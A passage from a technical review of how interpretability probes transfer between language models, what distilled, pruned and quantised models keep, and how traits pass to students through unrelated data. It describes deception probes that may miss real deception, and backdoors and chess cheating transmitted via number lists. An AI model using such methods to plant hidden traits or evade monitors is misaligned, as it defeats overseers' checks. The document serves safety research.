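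The earlier study also found almost no correlation (about −0.07) between how well a map fitted and how much it changed the target model's answers. A probe or steering vector moved with a well-fitting map therefore still needs to be tested on the target model.

### How much a successful transfer proves

The 102% recovery may come largely from how the map was fitted rather than from a refusal mechanism that the two models share. If the map fits both harmful and harmless prompts well, it must send A's average for each group close to B's average for the same group. It then also sends the difference between A's averages close to the difference between B's, which is B's own refusal direction. This would happen with any two models that separate harmful from harmless requests, however differently they do it. The 54% recovery with the map fitted on ordinary questions is better evidence of shared structure,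 because that map was not fitted on sets of harmful and harmless requests.

Bosco and Srinivasan (*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, 2026) raise the same concern and use a rotation instead, because it can't stretch or reshape the space. They transferred a probe for harmful requests from Llama 3.1 8B to Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention heads. On the hardest category of prompts, which they left out of the fitting data, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own probe. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the transferred probe's AUROC fell to 0.33, below chance.

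This is a stricter test, but a rotation can still turn any single direction into any other. If the prompts used to fit the rotation differ mainly in whether they are harmful, the rotation will line up the two models' harm directions for that reason alone. A sharper control would shuffle the prompts within the harmful group and within the harmless group, so that harmful prompts are still matched with harmful prompts but individual requests are not matched with themselves. If the probe still transferred, then transfer would require only that both models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

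The evidence is mixed on whether a rotation is enough to map one model's activations onto another's. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models trained separately on different languages, using one model's activation for a sentence to find the sentence's translation among another model's activations. This succeeded 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% with a rotation. More flexible maps predicted the activations more accurately but found fewer translations. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, rotations had an average R² of −0.56 on factual questions, while ridge regression reached 0.34.

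The choice of measure may explain part of this disagreement. Suppose a coordinate in A and its counterpart in B each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.4. Regression multiplies A's value by 0.4 to allow for the uncertainty, and gets an R² of 0.16. A rotation can't shrink the value, so its R² is −0.2 even when it pairs the right coordinates. A rotation with a negative R² may therefore still carry a direction correctly.

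Transferring the refusal direction from A to B saved no labelling, because a direction built in B from the same 16 prompts per group recovered 97% of the full effect. Armstrong and colleagues see more value in transferring the correctness and review tools, because they could not build equally good ones from B's unlabelled activations. But whether a review is positive does not depend on the model, so anyone who still has the labelled reviews used for A can run them through B and build a review tool there without new labelling.

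Transfer is more valuable when the labels depend on what a model does. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied models that can call software tools and sometimes comply with harmful requests, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They built a direction from how often each small model made harmful calls, then transferred it to a larger model of the same family using a map fitted only on benign tool use. Subtracting the direction reduced unsafe calls by 35 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 8 in Ministral-3 14B.

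In Qwen3.5 27B, adding the direction carried over from another model changed the rate of unsafe calls by 76 points, while adding the model's own direction changed it by less than one. This is probably because Qwen3.5 27B rarely misbehaved, which left few examples for building its own direction. If so, a less cautious small model could help researchers study a behaviour that is rare in a larger one.

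However, these effects are uncertain. The Llama 70B reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which AI model judged the responses. Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points, but directions built from real activations with shuffled labels were a tougher control. In one Llama 70B test, such a direction had a larger effect (47 points) than the transferred direction (28 points). Random vectors are too weak a control because, in a high-dimensional space, they probably miss most of the directions along which activations vary.

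### Truth, deception and harmful intent

There is less evidence of transfer for the probes that safety researchers would most like to reuse. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) looked for attention heads that track whether an answer is faithful to the text supplied with it. Fine-tuned models largely inherited these heads from their base model, but the heads corresponded only weakly between families. A rotation between Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B improved the match, but it was still weaker than within a family.

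*Rift* (2026) describes each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 fixed, neutral prompts, instead of fitting a map between models. This gives every model the same 48 coordinates, so a deception probe trained on one model can run directly on another. The probe transferred between families, but this result became less reliable when the researchers controlled for text length, so some of the apparent transfer may reflect length rather than deception. A probe trained on English lies also detected lies in four other languages perfectly and passed the length control, which suggests that transfer between languages is a much easier test than transfer between models.

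A probe can fail even when it is moved only from a base model to its instruct version. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) applied harmful-intent directions from base models to their instruct versions without a map. In three of four families, they worked almost as well as the instruct models' own directions. In Gemma-3, post-training had rotated the direction by 73°, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 75% to 18%. The AUROC fell by only 0.057, so a researcher who checked only the AUROC could have missed the failure. Gemma-3 was also the exception in Jeong's comparison of base and instruct versions.

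### What limits transfer

Different tokenizers are less of an obstacle than Bello and colleagues expected, at least for tools that use one activation per prompt. They remain a problem for tools that work token by token. For example, a sparse feature that is active on the second half of a word has no obvious counterpart in a model that treats the word as one token. Chen and colleagues tested only pairs with a shared tokenizer, and Armstrong and colleagues did not test sparse features or circuits. Usama and Chang argue that findings about how models process their input should carry over between architectures, but findings about reasoning circuits should not. The successful transfers so far are compatible with this view, since most of the transferred tools respond to a property of the input text.

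A concept missing from the target model is hard to notice, because a linear map produces a vector either way. If a 70B model represents a long-term plan and a 1B model does not, the plan direction will still map to some direction in the 1B model. Testing that direction requires examples of long-term planning by the 1B model, which it can't provide without the concept.

A transfer test can also be uninformative when the target model's own probe or steering vector works poorly. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal of 20 ordered pairs of models, in which transferred vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time, the targets' own vectors 68.0%, and the baseline 65.7%. The difference between transferred vectors and the targets' own was not statistically significant, and the targets' own vectors barely beat the baseline, so there was little effect to transfer.

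Unusual inputs are probably the most serious limit for safety. A map can transfer a refusal direction well because harmful requests are easy to collect. Deception is harder because the relevant activations would come from a model that is actually deceiving someone, perhaps late in a long task, and researchers can't be sure the map covers those activations if they don't know when they occur. A transferred deception probe could pass every test on instructed lies and still miss actual deception.

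## What distilled, pruned and quantised models keep of the original's mechanisms

Compact models keep some of the original's mechanisms almost unchanged and lose others, and neither similarity scores nor general test results reliably show which. A safety finding about the original may therefore not apply to the compact version, even though this should be the easiest case for reusing one, because developers make compact models from models that researchers may already have studied.

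### The distillation loss

In distillation, a developer trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Each model's logits z first go through a softmax with a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% at T = 2. A higher temperature therefore gives the less likely tokens more weight in the comparison. The full loss usually adds ordinary training on text:

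loss = (1 − α) · H(y, p_student) + α · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

H is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to y, the token that actually comes next. The KL divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much matching the teacher contributes to the loss.

This loss does not compare activations. Suppose a teacher continues "3, 4, 5" by finding the last number and adding one. A student could do the same, or it could memorise common strings such as "3, 4, 5, 6". If both methods give the same probabilities on the training text, the loss is the same. They would give different probabilities on a text that puts other words between the numbers. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) makes the general point that training constrains only the outputs that the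 developer compares, on the inputs that the developer uses.

Training on text the teacher has written constrains the student even less. If the teacher gives one answer a probability of 60% and always writes its most likely answer, the training text always contains that answer, and the student learns to give it a probability of nearly 100%. The student is then just as accurate but badly calibrated, meaning its probabilities no longer match how often it is right. Wang lists calibration among the properties that students do not automatically inherit, along with the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer. In a test of distilled code models that Wang also cites, the students kept their accuracy on the usual benchmarks, but under adversarial attack their performance fell by up to 285% more than the teachers' did.

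### A counting circuit in teacher and student

DistilGPT-2 is Hugging Face's distilled version of GPT-2 small. It has 6 layers instead of 12, each of the same width, and 82 million parameters instead of 124 million. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) had both models predict the next number in texts of the form "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". The correct number's logit was higher than that of the last number in the text by 6.1 in GPT-2 and 3.8 in DistilGPT-2. This makes the correct number about 450 times as likely as the repeated one in GPT-2 and about 43 times as likely in DistilGPT-2.

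To find the circuits, the researchers replaced each component's output with its average over scrambled sequences and kept the components whose replacement cut the gap by at least 20%. In the teacher, three attention heads perform most of the computation the paper describes. One links each number to the numbers before it, one carries the numbers to the final position, and one attends from the final position to the last number. Two MLPs, in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), then produce the next number.

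The student has a counterpart for each of the three heads. A single MLP in its layer 4 resembles two of the teacher's MLPs, with similarity scores of 0.63 and 0.69, so the student seems to have merged them. Haskins and Adams found no counterpart for a fourth teacher head, which detects repeated items. They also found none for an MLP that pushed the teacher towards repeating the last number, and losing that MLP probably helps the student.

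The student also depends more heavily on each head it has kept. The table shows the percentage of the gap that the researchers reported disappearing when they disabled one head. Multiplying it by each model's original gap gives the loss in logits.

| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Links each number to earlier ones | 33% (2.0 logits) | 88% (3.3 logits) |
| Carries numbers to the final position | 42% (2.5 logits) | 73% (2.7 logits) |
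| Finds the last number | 35% (2.1 logits) | 78% (2.9 logits) |

The percentages overstate the difference because the student starts with a smaller gap. Measured in logits, disabling the second head does almost the same damage in both models.

### How fragile the students are

Haskins and Adams repeated the test on two more pairs: BERT and DistilBERT, and Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B, which NVIDIA made by removing half of the Llama model's layers and retraining the rest through distillation. In each model, they disabled every head and MLP one at a time and averaged the drops in performance.

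| Pair | Average drop, teacher | Average drop, student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.1% | 12.2% | 4.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 0.8% | 2.2% | 2.6 |

They conclude that distillation makes models less robust. But each student has half as many layers as its teacher, and so half as many components. If the same work were spread evenly over those components, each would matter twice as much and the ratio would be 2 without any change in how the model works, so only the excess over 2 needs another explanation.

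The Llama pair provides the best evidence that the compressed model has somewhat more individually important components than its teacher. Minitron did slightly better than its teacher on the counting task, with a gap of 4.9 logits against 4.2, so a small starting gap did not inflate its percentages. Eight of its components each accounted for at least 20% of the gap, compared with two in the teacher. On short factual questions, 1.9% of Minitron's components each accounted for more than 10% of the gap, compared with 0.7% of the teacher's.

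The pattern also has exceptions. Disabling the last MLP in BERT removed 77% of the gap, while disabling the similar MLP in DistilBERT removed only 5%.

Haskins and Adams suggest that this fragility could make students less reliable on unusual inputs. That may be true, but they disabled parts of the models, which doesn't happen in deployed products, and did not test unusual inputs. Having fewer backup components could help interpretability, because without backup heads like the ones in GPT-2's Mary-and-John circuit, it would be easier to tell what each head normally does.

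### One circuit lost and another kept

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the same two GPT-2 models on two tasks with well-studied circuits.

The first was the Mary-and-John task, where the model has to end the sentence with the name that appears only once. On 1,000 prompts, GPT-2 scored the right name above the repeated one 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so DistilGPT-2's errors are systematic. The researchers suggest that it may give a higher score to whichever name appears more often, but they did not test this.

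They also multiplied each layer's output by the unembedding matrix to measure how much it directly raised the right name above the wrong one. GPT-2's layer 9 contributed 2.74 logits, while no layer of DistilGPT-2 contributed more than 0.02. They then looked for DistilGPT-2 heads with attention patterns similar to those of GPT-2's five main name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. Some patterns had correlations as high as 0.78, but none of DistilGPT-2's heads showed the preference for the right name that makes a head a name mover.

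In the second task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. GPT-2 gave valid endings a total probability of 0.855 and DistilGPT-2 gave them 0.750, or 87.7% as much, without correcting for guessing. The starting year is attended to by head 1 of layer 9 in GPT-2 and head 1 of layer 4 in DistilGPT-2, and the two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945.

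Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives distillation if its critical steps fit within the student model's depth, and collapses otherwise. They present this as a candidate explanation, since they studied only two circuits in one pair of models.

### Two accounts of the same failure

Haskins and Adams had already tried the Mary-and-John task on this pair of models. They reported that heads in the student "appear to copy across functionality effectively" from the teacher, with changes like those in the counting circuit, whereas Faumi and Sumanathilaka reported a complete collapse.

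The two studies got similar measurements, and both found that DistilGPT-2 can't do the task. In the earlier study, the right name's logit was 3.26 higher than the repeated name's in GPT-2 and 0.29 lower in DistilGPT-2. In the later study, it was 2.94 higher and 0.47 lower.

The accounts differ because the two groups used different tests for whether a head had survived. Haskins and Adams chose one teacher head for each function and compared attention patterns by eye. The student's head that attends to the previous token looked almost identical to the teacher's. Its best candidate for a name mover had a similar pattern but put much less attention on the right name, which Haskins and Adams called a loose match. Faumi and Sumanathilaka required a name mover to favour the right name over the repeated one, and found no head that did.

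Their requirement is the better test of whether the mechanism works, because a name mover that doesn't favour the right name can't produce the right answer. Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than either makes alone, which is that DistilGPT-2 has kept some early parts of the circuit but not its function. The student may still have a weaker version of the mechanism, since neither group searched every head for one.

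Percentage changes are not a useful way to compare the student with the teacher on this task, because the student's gap is only −0.29 logits. A change of 0.15 logits is about half of that gap but only 5% of the teacher's, so even trivial changes look large in the student. Haskins and Adams report that disabling single heads does proportionally more damage in the student on this task too, but their comparison relies on these percentages.

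### Scores that miss a lost circuit

Both groups also computed overall similarity scores, but a developer could not have detected the lost circuit from either one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared layers at the same relative depth, using a form of CKA that corrects for width. The average was 0.92, and even the late layers scored 0.79. Perplexity, the usual measure, rose from 11.5 to 17.6 on children's stories, which showed that the student was worse. They argue that perplexity doesn't reveal the loss either, which is true in the sense that it can't identify which ability has gone.

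Haskins and Adams designed a score to track mechanisms more closely. It pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component and averages the following over all pairs:

similarity × (1 − |influence in teacher − influence in student|)

A component's influence is the damage caused by disabling it, scaled so that the most important component in each model has a value of 1. The Mary-and-John task scored 0.92. A version of the counting task with number words scored 0.94, although the student fails that task too: its logit for the repeated number is 1.6 higher than for the correct one.

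Because the score is an average over all components, it can stay high even when the student has lost the mechanism behind a task. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and most of them have little influence on any one task. If ten of these 156 components carried out the task and the student had lost the functions of all ten, the score would fall by at most 0.06. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, still scored 0.77 on counting. A developer who wants to know whether a particular mechanism has survived should test it directly.

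The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran GPT-2's autoencoders on DistilGPT-2, a feature's activations in the two models had an average correlation of about 0.53 at matching middle and late layers, but almost zero at one early pair. A feature labelled in the teacher can therefore mean something else in the student, or be inactive.

### Copied heads or relearned ones

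Faumi and Sumanathilaka note that DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other GPT-2 layer, and that distillation then adjusted the copy. They describe the student as having "remapped" the comparison head from layer 9 to layer 4, but a simpler explanation is that the developers put it there when they copied the layers.

The head numbers support this explanation. The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a student that relearned a function from scratch would have only a one in 12 chance of using the same head number as its teacher. Yet the four closest matches that Haskins and Adams report, across both tasks, all have the same number:

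| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Links each number to earlier ones | layer 4, head 4 | layer 2, head 4 |
| Carries numbers to the final position | layer 7, head 11 | layer 3, head 11 |
| Finds the last number | layer 9, head 1 | layer 4, head 1 |
| Attends to the previous token | layer 4, head 11 | layer 2, head 11 |

This would happen by chance about once in 21,000 times, unless the researchers looked first at heads with the same number. In their three rougher matches, including the one for the name mover, the paired heads have different numbers. The head in the third row is also the comparison head from the later study, so the two groups found the same pair of heads on different tasks. Comparing the weights of the two heads directly would show whether one is a copy of the other.

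If these heads are copies, the student's limited depth becomes a less convincing explanation. The Mary-and-John circuit has about four successive steps, which could fit into six layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat every circuit head above GPT-2's layer 5 as structurally absent from the student, but a student made from alternate layers should have started with some of them. The circuit may have failed because the developers removed layers that performed necessary steps, and distillation did too little to restore them.

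Copying also weakens one of their tests. Seven of the circuit's heads are in GPT-2's first six layers. They tested the heads at the same positions in DistilGPT-2 and found almost no effect on the names task. If the student's layer 4 was copied from a later teacher layer, its head 11 is not the counterpart of head 11 in GPT-2's layer 4, and the lack of an effect there means little. The low accuracy and the search for name movers do not depend on matching heads by position.

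Head 5 of layer 1 mattered nearly as much for the years task in DistilGPT-2 as in GPT-2. Yet in GPT-2 this head detects repeated items in the counting task, and Haskins and Adams found no such behaviour in DistilGPT-2's version of the head. The head may have different functions in the two tasks.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the distillation loss. That would require a third model that starts from the same copied layers and trains on the same text without a teacher. If that model kept the same heads as the student, the copied weights would explain why they survived. For anyone monitoring a compact model, if the developer says which layers the student started from, the first place to look for a known mechanism is the same head number in the copied layer.

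### Features in models distilled from R1

Some students start as complete models and learn to reason from a teacher's written output, so they gain abilities instead of losing layers. DeepSeek made several by training Qwen models on text from R1, its large reasoning model. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared the 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions with the Qwen models they came from. They trained a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for both models, on a mixture of R1's reasoning and general text.

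Most of the 32,768 features were shared. Among those specific to the distilled models, some were active when the model's output expressed doubt about its reasoning, often at the word "Wait", and others when it checked a calculation. Steering with one feature made a model produce very long reasoning about "What is 5-1?", and steering with another made it reach its answer sooner. The 14B model seemed to have more features of its own than the smaller models did.

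To test whether the features matter, Baek and Tegmark disabled the ones most active at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The scores of those words fell significantly in the distilled models and hardly changed in the base models. But they disabled only features that were stronger in the distilled model, so a smaller effect in the base model was to be expected. The steering results are more persuasive because they show a change in how the model reasons.

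The study compares each student with the same model before distillation and doesn't examine R1. It shows that distillation added features to the students, but not that R1 uses the same ones. On this evidence, we can't assume that a safety finding about how R1 checks its work also holds in its students.

### Students copy their teachers' mistakes

A student learns whatever the teacher's probabilities contain, including errors. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 students and comparison models on images, audio and text to measure how many of the teacher's correct predictions and errors they pick up. Their language models were tiny transformers that predict the next character in Shakespeare's text correctly about 57% of the time.

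In the main language experiment, the student had the same architecture and starting weights as the teacher. The researchers compared it with a control trained independently from the same starting weights, with the data in a different order, and a second control distilled from a fake teacher that gave every character the same probability. Compared with the better control, distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher's correct predictions by just over 2 percentage points and with its incorrect predictions by up to 10 points.

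Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation transfers errors disproportionately. Distillation does raise agreement with the teacher much more on the teacher's wrong predictions than on its right ones, but ordinary imitation could produce that difference. Two good models already agree on most correct answers, because there is only one correct answer to give, so their agreement there has little room to rise. Suppose a control model agrees with the teacher on 90% of the characters that the teacher gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. A student that closed a fifth of the gap to full agreement in each case would gain 2 points on the right predictions and 10 on the wrong ones. Reporting the share of each gap that distillation closed would show whether errors transfer more easily.

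Even if they don't, the student still makes more of the teacher's mistakes than it would have made alone. In a second experiment, the researchers planted a specific mistake by changing every "the" to "tha" in a teacher's training text. They then used that teacher to train students, and counted how the models completed "th" in a fixed set of prompts.

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
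| Independently trained control | 106 | 665 |
| Student, α = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, α = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, α = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The control's 106 cases probably come from words such as "that". The effect of α follows from the loss. At T = 1, training pulls the student towards a mixture of the real text and the teacher's probabilities:

target = (1 − α) · text + α · p_teacher

If the text has "e" and the teacher gives "a" 60% and "e" 40%, the target for "a" is 6% at α = 0.1, 30% at α = 0.5 and 54% at α = 0.9. The mistake becomes the most likely choice only at α = 0.9, so the risk of inheriting the teacher's faults is greatest when a developer relies mainly on the teacher. The planted mistake is at least visible in the teacher's outputs, unlike traits that pass to the student through data that seems unrelated to them.

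Higher temperatures reduced the copying of errors but also reduced the benefit of distillation. Training the student to match the teacher's intermediate activations did not prevent the copying. Wider students copied more errors than narrower ones, so limited capacity may offer some accidental protection. It is uncertain how far these results apply to large language models, which have much larger vocabularies and more varied data.

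### Training the student to use the teacher's mechanism

If matching outputs doesn't preserve a mechanism, a developer could add the mechanism to the training objective. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The two tasks were to remember which object is in which box, and to work out where a story character believes an object is after someone has moved it in the character's absence.

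The method has three steps:

1. Find the attention heads that carry out the task in the teacher.
2. Pair them with student heads by disabling heads one at a time in each model and comparing the resulting accuracy.
3. Train only the paired heads in the student, with a penalty for every pair whose activations differ:

loss = task loss + λ · Σ (1 − CKA of each pair)

On the box task, the 3B student started at 72% accuracy and the teacher scored 85%. Training the whole student on the teacher's outputs raised its accuracy to 78%. Circuit distillation raised it to 82% while changing only about 11% of the heads. Pairing the heads at random lowered accuracy to 63%. The gains on the belief task were smaller: circuit distillation raised the student's accuracy from 58% to 65%, and training on outputs raised it to 63%.

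Wadhwa and colleagues then used new prompts to test whether the mechanism itself had transferred to the 1B student. CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, but the training had directly rewarded this similarity, so two other changes are better evidence. In the three pairs that matter most for fetching the object, the student's heads increased their attention to the right object from 37% to 56%, compared with 44% after training on outputs alone. The student's heads also became closer to their partners in causal importance, with the rank correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on outputs alone.

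The pairing rule is a weak point because it matches heads by the accuracy each model has left after the head is disabled, not by how far accuracy falls. Disabling a student head that contributes nothing leaves the 3B student at 72%, so the rule pairs that head with a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's accuracy by 13 points. Two heads can also be equally important but perform different functions. The method still works better than random pairing, so a better rule might improve it further.

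The main limitation for safety is that the developer must already know the circuit and have access to the teacher's activations. The student must also start with a weak version of the ability. Circuit distillation could help preserve a mechanism that researchers understand, but it does not protect mechanisms that nobody has found.

### Pruning and quantisation

The circuit studies are partly studies of pruning, because DistilGPT-2 and Minitron were both initialised by removing half of their teachers' layers. To make Minitron, NVIDIA chose which 16 of Llama's 32 layers to keep by their effect on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and then retrained the model on 94 billion tokens. This method protects the abilities that the test measures, but it would not protect a layer that contributes little to WinoGrande, even if refusing harmful requests depended on it. Retraining might restore the behaviour.

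Quantisation leaves every head and layer in place. An 8-bit scheme typically stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127, multiplied by a scale shared across a group of weights. If the largest weight in a group is 0.5 and a typical one is 0.02, the values that can be stored are about 0.004 apart, and rounding adds an error of around 6% of a typical weight. If the errors are independent, the output of a matrix quantised this way points in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine of about 0.998. Errors build up over many layers, but they should mostly affect decisions that were already close. A refusal test with only obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests could therefore miss the change.

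Jeong found that quantisation had a much larger effect on emotion representations. Jeong used the generation method, which takes activations from stories the model writes, and intended to keep all other settings the same. The correlation between the 8-bit and 16-bit versions' arrangements of 20 emotions was 0.215 in Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.527 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Jeong concludes that quantisation fundamentally rearranges Mistral's emotion geometry.

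These correlations probably overstate how much quantisation changes the representations, because the two versions may have generated different stories. The models always picked the most probable next token, so when two tokens were almost equally probable, a rounding error could change which one was picked and alter the rest of the story. The activations would then differ even if both versions represented emotions in the same way.

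The result still matters for anyone who reads emotions or other states from text that a model is generating, because a direction built on the 16-bit version may not match one built in the same way on the 8-bit version. Researchers could test whether the representations themselves have changed by having both versions read the same passages and comparing the activations. Jeong already has suitable passages from the comparison of twelve models, but ran them only at 16 bits.

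## Traits that pass from teacher to student unintended

Subliminal learning is harder to detect than a copied mistake because the training data has no visible connection to the trait. Developers often train models on text from another company's model, so it matters whether subliminal learning happens only between models with a common origin.

### Owls and number lists

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their best-known experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model:

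1. They gave the model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that began "You love owls". This made it the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, without the system prompt. This copy was the student.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

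The share of answers naming owls rose from about 12% to about 60%. Students trained on lists from the model without the owl prompt showed no such rise.

Scientific American reported that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects the filters missed some meaningful references to the trait. Two other results make this unlikely for the owl preference. Tang and colleagues note that shuffling the numbers among the lists sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, though any numbers that meant "owl" would still have meant it after the shuffle. The preference also did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, though a meaningful hint should work on any capable model.

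### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the topic of the data may not matter. It makes three assumptions:

- The teacher and the student start from the same weights.
- The teacher takes one small gradient step that reduces some loss L, such as a penalty for not naming owls.
- The student takes one small gradient step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's, on any inputs at all.

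The student's step then reduces L as well, unless it happens to be exactly perpendicular to the teacher's step.

To see why, let Δ be the direction of the teacher's step, which is the direction in which L falls fastest, and let ε be its size. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training inputs change with each weight. The step changes the teacher's outputs by about εJΔ, which is the gap that the student has to close. If the student minimises half the squared gap, its gradient step points along:

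Δ_S = Jᵀ(εJΔ)

The dot product of the two directions is:

Δ · Δ_S = ε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, and any small step whose dot product with Δ is positive reduces L. The same argument works when the student matches probabilities instead of minimising a squared gap.

Suppose a model has only two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. Its owl score is 2u + v, and the number it writes is u. A gradient step that raises the owl score moves the teacher's weights to u = 0.2 and v = 0.1, so its owl score is 0.5 and it writes 0.2. A student that starts from the same weights and learns only to write 0.2 ends at u = 0.2 and v = 0. Its owl score is 0.4, although it never trained on a question about owls. In a different model, the owl score might be v − 2u, and learning to write 0.2 would lower it to −0.4.

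The common start matters because the proof uses the same J for the teacher and the student. With two different matrices, the dot product could be positive, negative or zero, so transfer would be possible but not guaranteed. The theorem therefore shows that a common start is sufficient in an idealised case, but not that it is necessary. It also doesn't predict the size of the effect, and it doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher's weights never changed and the student took many steps.

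### A steering vector hidden in the numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that does cover a teacher whose trait comes only from a prompt, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They argue that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector added to the model's activations. The vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student can imitate those numbers by learning the same vector, and then it talks about cats too.

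To test this, they measured in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma-3 4B how the prompt shifted the teacher's average activations and how fine-tuning shifted the student's. The two shifts became closely aligned during training. When a student was trained on ordinary numbers instead, the cosine similarity between its shift and the teacher's was only about 0.1. Removing the teacher's shift vector from its activations while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the trait.

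The account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, students generally learned those whose vectors could steer the original model (rank correlation 0.75). Four animals whose vectors had no steering effect did not pass at all.

A student may pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that training a student on numbers from a teacher prompted to prefer emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". They compared 30 candidate answers for each teacher. The teacher's own answer gained the most in 25% of cases, compared with 3% by chance, and a different answer did in the rest. The gains tended to go to similar traits, and steering the student with the teacher's vector predicted the pattern fairly well. Testing a student only for the teacher's exact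 trait could therefore miss a related one.

Blank and colleagues use the same account to explain why subliminal learning fails between models. Two models may both have a "cat" vector, but its side effects on numbers depend on the rest of the network. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo-3 7B text that the other had generated when prompted to show a trait, and tested whether adding the receiving model's own vector for that trait made the text easier to predict. The vectors improved prediction most reliably on text from the same model. OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, so training OLMo on those numbers should push it away from those vectors.

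This evidence is indirect, because Blank and colleagues did not train a student on the other model's numbers. Still, it is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a linear map can carry a refusal direction between model families. They fitted the map on activations from both models, whereas a student in distillation learns only from the teacher's outputs.

Blank and colleagues reported that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimiser (a training method that scales the update for each weight separately) and occurs only when the developer trains a small add-on to the model. Tang and colleagues showed that neither condition is necessary by producing it in Pythia 160M with plain gradient descent on all the weights, using a much higher learning rate.

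### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A preference for cats is easy to induce with a prompt or a vector. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits that are harder to induce, using teachers and students built on the same Qwen base model.

In one experiment, the teacher learned to imitate a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. The student then trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to everyday requests, with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. A steering vector optimised directly for the task reached 39% on ordinary inputs. When the researchers added 0.5 to every input, the vector fell to 11% but the student fell only to 29%, so the student had learned something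 that this single vector did not capture.

The other traits passed in part:

- **Letter counting:** The student's accuracy rose from 27% to 60% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The teacher scored 95%.
- **A backdoor:** The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number lists did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for other prompts.
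- **Cheating at chess:** A teacher steered to cheat against a chess program wrote number lists. Students trained on them tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

The backdoor is the most worrying for safety, because a test without female names would find nothing wrong with the student.

Most of these results depended on giving the student more than the teacher's text. For the random network, the student had to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. When the student trained on text alone, it learned the format of the answers but did no better than always guessing the average. The backdoor passed through text alone, but this took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000.

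### Whether a common origin is necessary

Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic test of a common origin, using the Pythia, PolyPythia and DataDecide models to vary one shared property at a time. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on number lists the teachers generated, and measured the probability each student assigned to that animal. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference.

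The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column gives the median gain over a matched control among those students only.

| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
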